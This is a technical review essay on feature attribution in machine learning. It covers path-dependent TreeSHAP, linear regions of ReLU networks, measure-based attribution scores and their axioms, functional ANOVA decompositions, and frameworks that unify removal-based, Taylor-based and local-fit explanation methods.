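In the example tree, let the baseline be (0.2, 0.1). The leaf with value 8 requires the actual values of both features, so each feature gets 4. The leaf with value 4 requires the actual x₁ and the baseline x₂, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −2. The total scores are (6, 2), which add up to the difference in output, 8 − 0.

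The path-dependent version needs no reference data. When a split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. The result depends on the order of the tree's splits, although *Explainable AI for Trees* describes it as a conditional expectation. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives two trees with identical predictions whose scores for x₁ have opposite signs. The example uses 2,500 data points: 500 at (0, 0), 250 at (0, 0.4), 250 at (0.7, 0) and 1,500 at (0.7, 0.4).

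We can see how the sign flips by choosing simple outputs for these points. Let the model output 0 when x₂ is 0, 10 at (0.7, 0.4) and 11 at (0, 0.4). Now explain the input (0.7, 0.4), and consider the step where only x₁ is present:

- A tree that asks about x₁ first averages over the points with x₁ = 0.7. Of these, 6/7 have the high value of x₂, so the average is 8.57. This is the conditional value.
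- A tree that asks about x₂ first splits all the points before it uses x₁. Of these, 70% have the high value of x₂, so the average is 7. This is the marginal value.

Repeating the calculation for the other subsets gives x₁ a score of 0.59 in the tree that starts with x₁ and −0.12 in the tree that starts with x₂. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore violates implementation invariance, and no measure that is independent of the tree can reproduce it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also constructs two trees that compute the same function but rank the features differently under path-dependent TreeSHAP. The two trees have the same marginal scores.

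Few other models allow such fast exact calculations. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that with independent features, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For a tree, that average is a short sum over leaves, but computing it is intractable even for logistic regression, which only passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve.

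### ReLU networks

Within each region of a ReLU network, the output is an affine function, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. This is because, for a fixed pattern of active units, the units with a positive input pass it on unchanged and the others output 0. The inputs that produce this pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex region, which need not be a box. A network with N ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it has finitely many regions.

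*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through a network with two layers of three units. The first layer's units receive x₁, x₂ and −x₂. In the region where x₂ > x₁ > 0, only the third unit is inactive, and the second layer's units receive x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0. The first two units of the second layer are active, and the network outputs their difference, (x₂ − x₁) − x₂ = −x₁. The coefficients in this region are (−1, 0), and the constant is 0. For any network, we get the coefficients by setting the rows of inactive units to zero in each weight matrix and multiplying the matrices together.

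Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, explain a prediction by the coefficients of the region that contains the input. These are the gradient of the network's output before the final conversion to probabilities. A measure can instead combine many regions. Let a_P be the coefficients in region P and b_P the constant. Splitting the integral by region gives

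φᵢ(x, f) = Σ ∫_P (a_P · y + b_P) dμᵢ,ₓ(y) = Σ μᵢ,ₓ(P) · (a_P · m_P + b_P)

Here m_P is the region's centre of mass, the average position in P under the measure. The second step holds because the average of an affine function is its value at the average position. If the measure is positive and the region is convex, m_P lies inside the region, so the region contributes its weight times f(m_P).

Take ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the unit square with uniform partial dependence. The output is positive only when x₂ is above 1 − x₁, so direct integration gives

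φ₁ = ∫ (x₁ + y − 1) dy from 1 − x₁ to 1 = x₁²/2

For the region formula, we need only the region above the diagonal, where the coefficients are (1, 1) and the constant is −1. The part of the vertical line inside this region runs from x₂ = 1 − x₁ to x₂ = 1, so its length is x₁ and its centre is (x₁, 1 − x₁/2). The affine function equals x₁/2 at the centre, and multiplying by the length gives x₁²/2 again. At (0.8, 0.5) the scores are (0.32, 0.125).

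When weights can be negative, a region's total weight can be 0, which leaves it with no centre of mass. For example, occlusion on a linear model puts a weight of 1 on the input and −1 on another point in the same region, yet the score, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), can be nonzero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add a separate term, a_P · ∫_P y dμᵢ,ₓ(y), for such regions. The occlusion example contradicts their statement that the simpler sum of μᵢ,ₓ(P)·f(m_P) holds for signed measures whenever the regions are convex.

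### How many regions there are

The closed form is practical only if we can list the regions. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the largest possible number for one hidden layer with n units and d features:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s units out of n. With 100 units, this is 5,051 for two features but about 19 trillion for ten.

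*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number of linear regions in a ReLU network grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. For two features and five layers of ten units, the maximum is at least 25⁴ · 56, or about 22 million regions, while a single layer of 50 units can have at most 1,276. But Serra and colleagues show that if there are at least as many features as units, a single layer can have more regions than a deep network with the same number of units.

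Typical networks have far fewer regions than these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bound the average number of regions in randomly initialized networks, and the bound doesn't grow exponentially with depth. In two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks trained on handwritten digits, they counted roughly N²/2 regions for N units, which would be about 1,250 regions for 50 units, however the units are arranged in layers. The number changed little during training. But with d features the estimate is Nᵈ/d!, which is still too large to be practical for a large network that takes images.

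Stargalla and colleagues show that even counting the regions exactly is #P-hard for one hidden layer, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm. With two or more hidden layers, just deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. They also identify six definitions of a region in the literature, which give different counts. The scores are the same under all six, because splitting a region doesn't change the sum of its contributions.

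### Exact lines and approximate integrals

We need only the regions where the measure has weight. For Baseline Shapley, these are the regions that contain the corners of a box, so we can evaluate the model at the corners without computing the regions. A measure on a line is also manageable, but partial dependence with d features spreads its weight over a (d − 1)-dimensional slice. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes SplineCam, which computes the regions exactly, but typically only on a two-dimensional slice.

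Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point where a line enters a new region. They used it to compute Integrated Gradients exactly, since the gradient is constant on each segment. They then checked the usual approximation, which adds steps until the scores sum to roughly f(x) − f(x′), on three image classifiers:

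| Network | Gradients for the exact score | Error of the usual approximation | Steps for 5% error, usual sum | Steps for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The step counts leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. The errors are large because mistakes in individual scores can cancel in the total, so a correct sum is a weaker check on the software than it seems. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each step, usually needs fewer steps.

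Taimeskhanov and Garreau's software uses a grid when there are few features and the random draws described earlier when there are many, rather than listing regions. The error from random draws depends on how much the outputs vary, not on the number of regions. The closed form is thus more useful for theory, where it reduces a measure to a few numbers per region.

### Choosing a measure by its recall

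Taimeskhanov and Garreau use this reduction to look for the best measure. They start with linear models f(x) = w·x, where we know which features matter. A feature counts as important if the absolute value of its weight is above a threshold β, and as found if the absolute value of its attribution score is at least a threshold α. Recall is the share of important features that are found.

They consider measures that have positive weights adding up to 1 and don't depend on the input. A linear model has a single region, the whole cube, so the closed form becomes

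φᵢ = w · m⁽ⁱ⁾

where m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the centre of mass of feature i's measure. Only the centre matters, and the search over all measures becomes a search over points in the cube. Their theorem says that recall is highest if |w · m⁽ⁱ⁾| is at least α for every important feature. The centres for the other features can be anywhere.

That last part is a serious weakness. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and α is 0.5, so that only x₁ is important, and both features' measures are concentrated at the point (1, 0). Both features then score f(1, 0) = 1. Recall is perfect, but the scores don't distinguish the only feature the model uses from an unused one.

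Precision, the share of found features that are important, is only 1/2 here. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore add the condition that |w · m⁽ⁱ⁾| must be below α for every unimportant feature. Moving the measure for x₂ to (0, 0) satisfies this condition and gives scores of (1, 0).

Meeting both conditions makes recall and precision perfect, but maximizing precision alone doesn't guarantee maximum recall. Taimeskhanov and Garreau claim that it does, but the weights (1, 1) are a counterexample if we keep the measures at (1, 0) and (0, 0). The scores are again (1, 0), so precision is perfect, but the attribution misses one of the two important features.

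The same measures also fail for the weights (0, 1), where both features score 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau say that no measure is optimal for all models. For linear models without an intercept, however, placing feature i's measure at the point where feature i is 1 and the others are 0 gives the feature a score of wᵢ. This choice gives perfect recall whenever α is at most β. If α equals β, precision is also perfect, except when a weight lies exactly on the threshold.

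Success on linear models is again weak evidence of success on other models. For example, a point mass at (1/2, 1/2) and a uniform measure on the unit square have the same centre, but they give x₁²·x₂ scores of 1/8 and 1/6.

### The missing ground truth

For a nonlinear model, we don't know which features should count as important. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest using the coefficients of each region of a ReLU network as the ground truth and adding up the recall over all regions. They show that a measure is optimal if its centre satisfies the conditions for every region at once, but note that such a centre may not exist.

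The proposed target can also favor the wrong measure, because it tests a_P · m on the whole cube and leaves out the constant b_P. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), suppose both measures are at (0.5, 0.4). The active region's coefficients are (1, 1), so the test computes 0.9 for each feature and, with α = 0.5, finds both. But the network outputs 0 there, so both features score 0. In the inactive region no feature is important, so recall is undefined (0/0).

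Even a corrected version would assume that the gradient is the right attribution, because it would use each region's coefficients as the ground truth, and those coefficients are the gradient in that region. In the saturating model 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the only feature would then count as unimportant at x = 2, where the gradient is zero.

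## Limits of building attribution up from simple models

The constructive approach depends on getting the scores of simple models right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau begin with indicator functions because they want "a simple model for which we can be confident in the explanation". A box is easy to describe, but it is harder to say how much each of its conditions matters.

### Hard cases for the box scores

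The bank in the earlier example requires an income between 30,000 and 80,000 and debts of at most 10,000. The side-length rule gave a suitable income a score of 1/4. If incomes range from 0 to 100,000, the income interval covers half the range, so suitable debts get a score of 1/2.

An applicant who earns 50,000 and owes 20,000 therefore scores 1/4 for income and 0 for debts, although the bank rejects them only because of their debts.

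The rule also fails when a box spans the whole range of a feature. If the bank drops its income condition, income no longer affects the decision, but it still scores 1/4. Taimeskhanov and Garreau defend the side lengths by arguing that a condition matters less if it is almost always satisfied, so most of the credit should go to the other feature. The rule does give debt more credit than income, since suitable debts now score 1. But income's score should fall towards 0 as the income interval widens, and it stays at 1/4 because it depends only on the width of the debt interval.

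Models built from boxes have the same problem. For f = x₁, the first feature's score is x₁ and the second's is 1/2, so the unused feature x₂ scores higher than x₁ whenever x₁ is below 1/2.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses logic to decide which features matter. It calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. For the applicant who owes 20,000, debts alone guarantee rejection, so debts are relevant and income isn't, which is the opposite of what the box scores indicate.

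Létoffé and colleagues require a score of 0 for irrelevant features and for no others. No linear method can meet this requirement, even on boxes. If x₁ lies in its interval and x₂ doesn't, we can cut the box along feature 1 into two pieces so that x₁ lies in the first piece's interval but not the second's.

1. For the whole box and for the first piece, x₂ alone guarantees an output of 0 and x₁ alone doesn't. Feature 1 is irrelevant, so it must score 0 for both.
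2. By linearity, feature 1 must also score 0 for the second piece.
3. But x₁ lies outside the second piece, so x₁ alone guarantees an output of 0 there. Feature 1 is relevant and must not score 0.

We therefore have to give up either linearity or this link between scores and relevance. Létoffé and colleagues give up linearity by applying the Shapley value to a game in which a group of features has value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The game for the sum of two models is generally not the sum of their separate games.

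Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only one standard axiom, linearity, and it has critics too. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have called its counterpart for games "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. They also concede that the axiom seems necessary for the scores of additive models to be meaningful.

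### The axioms as conditions on the measures

The score of 1/2 for an unused feature violates the dummy axiom, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau dropped. Because every score in their framework is an integral of f against a measure, we can translate this axiom and others into conditions on the weights.

**Constant models.** As the intercept problem showed, these score 0 exactly when the measure's total weight is 0, which rules out the side-length measures.

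**The dummy axiom.** Summing the weights for feature j along each line on which only feature j varies gives a measure on the other features. The dummy axiom holds exactly when this measure is zero. A model that ignores feature j is constant along each of these lines, so the weights affect its score for feature j only through their sums. If the measure is zero, so is the score. Otherwise, some model that uses only the other features has a non-zero integral against the measure, which gives feature j a non-zero score.

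Occlusion passes this test because its two weights, 1 and −1, lie on the same line and cancel, but the side-length measures fail because their weights are all positive and can't cancel.

**Completeness.** The sum of all the scores is the integral of f against μ₁ + … + μ_d. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is also an integral of f, with a weight of 1 at x and −1 at x′. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, two different measures can't give the same integral for every continuous model. Completeness therefore holds exactly when

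μ₁ + … + μ_d = (point mass of 1 at x) + (point mass of −1 at x′)

Completeness requires a −1 at the baseline, which a sum of positive measures can't produce. The five measures that Taimeskhanov and Garreau use to recover known scores are all positive, so none of those scores is complete for any baseline.

The dummy condition also explains a conflict seen earlier with SHAP. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. Each line on which only one feature varies then contains just one possible input. If a measure uses only possible inputs, nothing else on the line can cancel that input's weight, so the dummy axiom forces the weight to be 0. Every weight is then 0, and every model gets a score of 0. With such data, any useful method in the framework must either violate the dummy axiom, as conditional SHAP does, or run the model on impossible inputs, as marginal SHAP does.

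The axioms can also narrow down the choice of measure. Suppose there are two features and the measures use only the four corners of the box between baseline and input. The dummy axiom allows only differences in which one feature changes, and completeness then ties the weights together:

φ₁ = p · [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x₂)] + (1 − p) · [f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂)]

φ₂ = (1 − p) · [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x′₂)] + p · [f(x′₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂)]

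The only number still free is p, feature 1's share of the interaction. Symmetry sets p to 1/2, which gives Baseline Shapley.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes the same narrowing for games with any number of players, following Weber (1988). Linearity alone allows any weight on each group's value. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only weighted sums of a player's contributions v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). If these weights are probabilities, completeness holds exactly when the score is an average over orders in which the players can join.

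One of their examples resembles the unused feature with a score of 1/2. In a game with three players, player 1 adds exactly 1 to every group it joins. If we score players by the average value of the groups they belong to, player 1 gets 4.25. If player 2's contribution to every group it joins then increases by 3, player 1's score rises to 5.75, although player 1 still adds only 1. Subtracting the average value of the groups without player 1 gives the correct score of 1 in both cases.

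### Subtracting the average

A similar subtraction turned partial dependence into the pure effect, and it improves the box scores too. The average output of a box over the unit square is its area, (b − a)(d − c). Subtracting this from the side-length scores gives the centred scores:

φ₁(x, 1_R) = (d − c) · [1 − (b − a)] if a < x₁ ≤ b, and −(d − c)(b − a) otherwise

φ₂(x, 1_R) = (b − a) · [1 − (d − c)] if c < x₂ ≤ d, and −(b − a)(d − c) otherwise

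If we cut a box into smaller boxes, their areas add up to the area of the original, so the new scores don't conflict with linearity. If the box spans the whole range of feature 1, then b − a = 1 and feature 1 gets a score of 0. The dummy axiom now holds for every model, because the weight we subtract cancels the original weight on each line. For f = x₁, the scores become x₁ − 1/2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

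In the bank example, the average output is 1/8. The table gives scores in the order (income, debts). The last column is the output minus the average and both centred scores.

| Applicant | Side-length scores | Centred scores | Relevant by the logic test | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | (1/4, 1/2) | (1/8, 3/8) | Both | 3/8 |
| Debts too high | (1/4, 0) | (1/8, −1/8) | Debts | −1/8 |
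| Income unsuitable | (0, 1/2) | (−1/8, 3/8) | Income | −3/8 |
| Fails both conditions | (0, 0) | (−1/8, −1/8) | Both | 1/8 |

A failed condition now gets a negative score, which makes more sense than 0. But the third applicant still gets a misleading explanation. The bank rejects them, so the output is 1/8 below average, yet their scores add up to +1/4. The remainder of −3/8 belongs to neither feature alone.

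For a continuous model, the centred score is the pure effect under a uniform distribution. Statisticians call this a main effect in functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance), which splits a model into parts that depend on different sets of features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define each part by averaging over the features outside its set and subtracting all the smaller parts. For x₁²·x₂ with a uniform distribution, this gives

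- the average: 1/6
- the main effect of x₁: (x₁² − 1/3)/2
- the main effect of x₂: (x₂ − 1/2)/3
- the interaction: (x₁² − 1/3)(x₂ − 1/2)

At (1, 1) these terms equal 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to the output of 1. The centred scores are therefore (1/3, 1/6), and the interaction of 1/3 remains unassigned. The interaction is 40% of the gap between the output and its average at this point. Over the whole square, it accounts for only about 19% of the variance in the output, so an interaction that is small overall can still be large for a particular prediction.

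### Who should get the interaction?

The pure, partial and full effects described earlier correspond to three ways of assigning the interaction:

| Each feature's share of the interaction | Scores at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (pure) | (1/3, 1/6) | 1/2 |
| Half (partial, the Shapley value) | (1/2, 1/3) | 5/6 |
| All of it (full) | (2/3, 1/2) | 7/6 |

The middle row matches the scores before centring only because half the interaction equals the average at this input. At (1, 0), the equal split gives (1/6, −1/3), while the scores before centring are (1/2, 0).

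A better score for boxes would not settle how to divide the interaction between features 1 and 2. The interaction at x is linear and sup-norm continuous in the model, so it has its own measure. We can add any fraction λ of this measure to feature 1's measure and the remaining 1 − λ to feature 2's. Every λ gives a method that is linear and sup-norm continuous, satisfies the dummy axiom, and has scores that add up to the output minus its average, so the framework gives no reason to prefer one λ to another.

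Examining boxes more closely doesn't help either, because our intuitions about them give clear answers only where the main methods already agree. The bank approves an applicant only if both conditions hold, so asking how much of the approval is due to income means asking how to divide an interaction. The scores are obvious only for boxes that restrict a single feature. Weighted sums of these boxes produce only additive models, for which completeness, dummy and linearity already fix every score.

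Leaving out interactions can hide a term's entire contribution to a prediction. Herbinger and colleagues use a model that contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of x₁. At (2, 1) this term equals 6, but it adds nothing to the main effect of either feature. Splitting the 6 equally gives each feature 3. Kumar and colleagues also find such splits unsatisfying, because when a model multiplies independent features that all average 0, every feature gets the same Shapley value, regardless of its own value.

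Main effects can also have the wrong sign. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative main effect. Its Shapley value was positive, because together with "bad" and with "enjoyable" it made the rating more favourable.

Herbinger and colleagues avoid choosing between pure, partial and full effects by splitting the data into regions. Where x₂ = 1, the term 3x₁x₂ equals 3x₁, so x₁ scores 6 under all three. But their algorithm uses the model to choose the regions, so the weights depend on the model, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau's framework doesn't allow.

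### Choosing the measure

The measure is as much a free choice as the baseline was. The uniform distribution depends on how we record the data, although Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe it as assuming no prior over the inputs. If we record a = x₁² instead of x₁, the model x₁²·x₂ becomes a·x₂. With a uniform distribution for a, the centred scores at (1, 1) change from (1/3, 1/6) to (1/4, 1/4). The score of x₂ rises by half, although neither x₂ nor any prediction has changed. Baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2) in both cases.

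The income range also matters. If one applicant earns a million and we therefore rescale incomes using a range of 0 to 1,000,000, the bank's income interval shrinks from 1/2 to 1/20 of the range, and the side-length score for suitable debts shrinks with it for every applicant.

The uniform choice is not new either. Gevaert and Saeys list IME, a Shapley-based method from 2010 that also removes features by averaging over a uniform distribution.

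A uniform measure also puts weight on inputs that never occur. The marginal distribution can do this too, but uniform draws also ignore the dependence among the absent features. For an image classifier, uniform draws produce random static, so a pixel's score is the network's average output on static with that pixel held fixed. After centring, this score is probably close to 0 for almost every pixel, and it explains little about how the network classifies photographs.

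Averages can mislead even when every input is possible. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so changing x₂ has no effect. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4 overall, 1 with x₁ fixed at 1, and 5/4 with x₂ fixed at 1. The centred scores are therefore (1/4, 1/2), so x₂ gets twice as much as x₁. The Shapley value, computed from the same averages, gives (0, 1/4). Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with this problem.

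They call such scores misleading, which is fair if we take the scores to describe what determined this prediction. But the score of x₂ correctly measures how much we should raise our estimate of the output if we learn only that x₂ = 1.

### Methods left out and tests not done

The framework excludes gradients and Integrated Gradients because they aren't sup-norm continuous, and it excludes every non-linear method. For example, Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves list an axiom from *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) that requires each feature of a linear model to score the square of its coefficient. Doubling the model multiplies these scores by four, so no linear method can satisfy the axiom. This exclusion matters little if we want to explain single predictions, because the axiom concerns global importance, where squares are natural because variance also grows with the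 square of the output. Excluding the logic-based scores of Létoffé and colleagues matters more, because those do explain single predictions.

In practice, the logic-based scores can rank features very differently from SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues compared the two on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap between each method's top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers but 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. The digits result fits their conclusion that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, but the iris result does not.

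Taimeskhanov and Garreau's software works with any model written in PyTorch, a common neural network library, but their paper doesn't compare the resulting scores with those of other methods on trained networks. The omission is understandable, since they turned to theory partly because attributions are so hard to test, but it leaves open whether any new measure explains a real network better than SHAP does. They plan to search for good measures numerically, which will require them to define what makes a measure good.

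### Are explicit assumptions an advantage?

Defenders of the constructive approach can reply that it at least makes its assumptions explicit. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods differ because of mathematical choices that often stay hidden, such as the value function, the baseline, the path or the distribution of altered inputs. For any method in the framework, the measure lists which inputs affect the score and by how much, so it records the combined effect of these choices. We can then test an axiom by adding up weights, or check whether a score depends on impossible inputs, without running the model.

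A simple measure also gives the score a plain meaning. A partial dependence score of 7.2, for example, means that the model outputs 7.2 on average when the feature keeps its value and the others vary. By contrast, Verdinelli and Wasserman complain that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, except that larger values suggest more importance.

This is an advantage over software that doesn't show users how it fills in absent features. The advantage over the axiomatic approach is smaller, because reporting a Baseline Shapley score together with its baseline also specifies the measure completely. Explicit weights can also be hard to read. With 30 features, the Baseline Shapley measure has about a billion point masses for each feature, and the formula that averages over orders is much easier to understand than a list of them.

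## Other frameworks that unify the methods

Describing methods by their measures leaves out gradients, Integrated Gradients and every rule that isn't linear in the model. Other researchers have tried to unify the methods with different building blocks, such as removed features, Taylor terms, local fits and backward paths through a network. Each covers only some of the methods, and two frameworks can describe the same method in opposite ways.

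### Removing features

We can learn how much a feature matters by taking it away and watching what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that three choices determine any method based on this idea:

1. How to remove features, for example by setting them to zero or by averaging over data.
2. Which behaviour of the model to observe, such as its prediction for one input or its loss (a measure of its error).
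3. How to summarize the results for all the groups of features that we could remove.

They place 26 existing methods in this scheme. Here are three of them:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| SHAP | Average over data, marginal or conditional | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over data, marginal | Loss over the whole dataset | Remove one feature at a time |

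The permutation test measures a feature's global importance by shuffling its values across the dataset and recording how much the model's error increases. It matches occlusion in the third choice and differs in the other two.

The choice of removal is the choice of value function again. To see the effect of the third choice, take the applicant whose income alone raises a credit score by 4 points, whose low debts alone raise it by 2, and who gains 10 from both. Four summaries of these numbers give four different answers:

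| Summary | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Include one feature alone | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 |
| Average score when the feature is present (RISE) | 7 | 6 |
| Remove one feature (occlusion) | 8 | 6 |

Some methods in the scheme return no scores at all. L2X, for instance, selects the most informative group of features for a single input.

The second choice can even reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose the correct credit score was 4 points above the baseline instead of 10. Removing debts then makes the prediction correct, so the squared error falls from 36 to 0. Debts score +6 if we observe the prediction and −36 if we observe the improvement in the loss. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which behaviour was observed could easily mistake one for the other.

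Since the three choices are independent, we can also combine them in new ways, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by doing so. They argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. This is a good reason to use it if we want to know how much information a feature's value carries about the output, but a poor one if we want to know what the model computes, because conditional averages gave half the credit to an unused feature in the example with the rare input (5, 5).

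The 26 methods include no gradient method, since a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change and removes nothing. (Fanale describes the framework as covering Integrated Gradients, but Covert and colleagues don't list it.)

Fumagalli and colleagues' framework, based on functional ANOVA, offers fewer ways to summarize the results and gets more theorems in return. Its building blocks are the weights w(T) from Shapley's proof, which game theorists call Möbius terms. As Herbinger and colleagues set it out, we choose:

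- the masking: baseline, marginal or conditional
- the behaviour: the prediction for one input, the variance of the output or the model's performance
- the share of each interaction: none (pure), part (partial) or all (full)

The three choices have three options each, which gives 27 kinds of score for a single feature. A fourth choice extends these scores to groups of features. In the credit example, including a feature alone gives its pure effect, the Shapley value gives its partial effect, and removing it gives its full effect. RISE doesn't fit, because its 7 points for income include half of the 2 points that debts contribute on their own.

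Herbinger and colleagues prove that two scores with the same masking and behaviour can differ only by a weighted sum of interactions. They also connect disagreement about single predictions to global importance. For independent features, the squared gaps between each feature's full and pure effects, averaged over the data and then summed, equal the gap between the full and pure scores for variance.

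We can check this by treating the earlier term 3x₁x₂ as the whole model, where x₁ has a variance of 1. Both features have a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 3x₁x₂, so the squared gap averages 9 for each feature, or 18 in total. The model's output has a variance of 9. Either feature alone explains none of this variance, and removing either one loses all of it, so the variance scores also differ by 9 for each feature. A global analysis of variance can therefore show how far pure and full local scores will disagree on average before anyone computes them.

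When features depend on each other, their marginal and conditional scores can differ. Herbinger and colleagues prove that every such gap comes from the ratio between the conditional and marginal densities, and that the two scores agree where this ratio is 1. For example, take the terms x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x₄ varies around x₃ with a standard deviation of 1. At x₄ = 1, the marginal pure effect of x₄ is 2. The conditional version is about 2.76, because it adds the average value of x₃ among inputs with x₄ = 1, which is about 0.76.

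This framework also doesn't cover gradients or Integrated Gradients. Its prediction that methods agree when features neither interact nor depend on each other therefore applies only to methods that remove features.

### Sharing out Taylor terms

In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) use a Taylor series to describe both gradient methods and removal methods. They expand the model around the input and evaluate the series at the baseline, which splits the difference in output into terms that involve one feature and terms that involve several. Each attribution method is then a rule for dividing these terms among the features. They rewrite fourteen methods in this form, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

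For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the series has five terms, which add up to the output of 1. The table shows how four methods divide each term between x₁ and x₂:

| Term | Value | Gradient×Input | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order, x₁ | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| First order, x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
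| Second order, x₁ alone | −1 | omitted | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Second order, x₁ with x₂ | −2 | omitted | omitted | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Third order, x₁ twice with x₂ | 1 | omitted | omitted | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Total | 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, an earlier version that covers seven methods, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) prove that Gradient×Input keeps only the first-order terms and that occlusion keeps every term that involves a single feature. Integrated Gradients keeps all the terms and divides each interaction in proportion to the exponents, as it did with the monomials that served as its atoms. It therefore splits a second-order interaction equally between its two features.

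Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a good method:

1. The terms that the method uses should add up to almost the whole difference in output.
2. Each single-feature term should go to its own feature, and each interaction only to the features involved, in shares that add up to the whole.
3. The baseline should change all features by similar amounts.

Gradient×Input and occlusion violate the first principle because their terms add up to 3 and 2, respectively, instead of 1. But the first two principles together are not enough to choose between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, since any shares that add up to 1 satisfy them. They even allow absurd scores, such as the (−1, 2) that the looping path gave for x₁·x₂. That path gives x₁ 2 times the interaction and x₂ −1 times the interaction, and these shares add up to 1.

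The third principle addresses the problem that a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest averaging over baselines that differ from the input by small random amounts.

But equal changes also alter the question. In the earlier investment model, lowering both investments by one dollar gives the gradient, (1.05, 10), which doesn't show how much of the forecast capital comes from each investment. Equal changes make little sense for features in different units, such as income in euros and age in years.

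Deng and colleagues report that methods following more of the principles did better in benchmarks on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. I would not put much weight on this, because they arrived at the principles by analysing existing methods, and counting how many principles a method follows treats a poor baseline and a missing interaction as equally bad.

The series itself can also fail. For the saturating model 1 − ReLU(1 − x), every Taylor term at x = 2 is 0, although the terms should add up to 1. Deng and colleagues suggest replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that resembles it:

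log(1 + e^(ku)) / k

A larger k brings the curve closer to ReLU, but once k exceeds about 1.8, the Taylor series around x = 2 stops converging at the baseline of 0, so adding terms doesn't bring the sum closer to the true difference. The Taylor description is therefore exact for polynomials and reliable for gently curved models, but ordinary ReLU networks are neither polynomial nor gently curved.

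The framework also leaves out the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, because these don't try to account for a difference from a baseline.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that seven other methods, like LIME, approximate the original model near the input with a linear model. Each method has its own neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which it compares the two models, and its own loss, which measures how closely they match there. Some methods match the models' outputs, and others match their slopes.

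| Method | Neighbourhood | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Bell curve around x | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Bell curve around x | Slopes |
| Gradient | The same bell curve as its width shrinks to 0 | Slopes |
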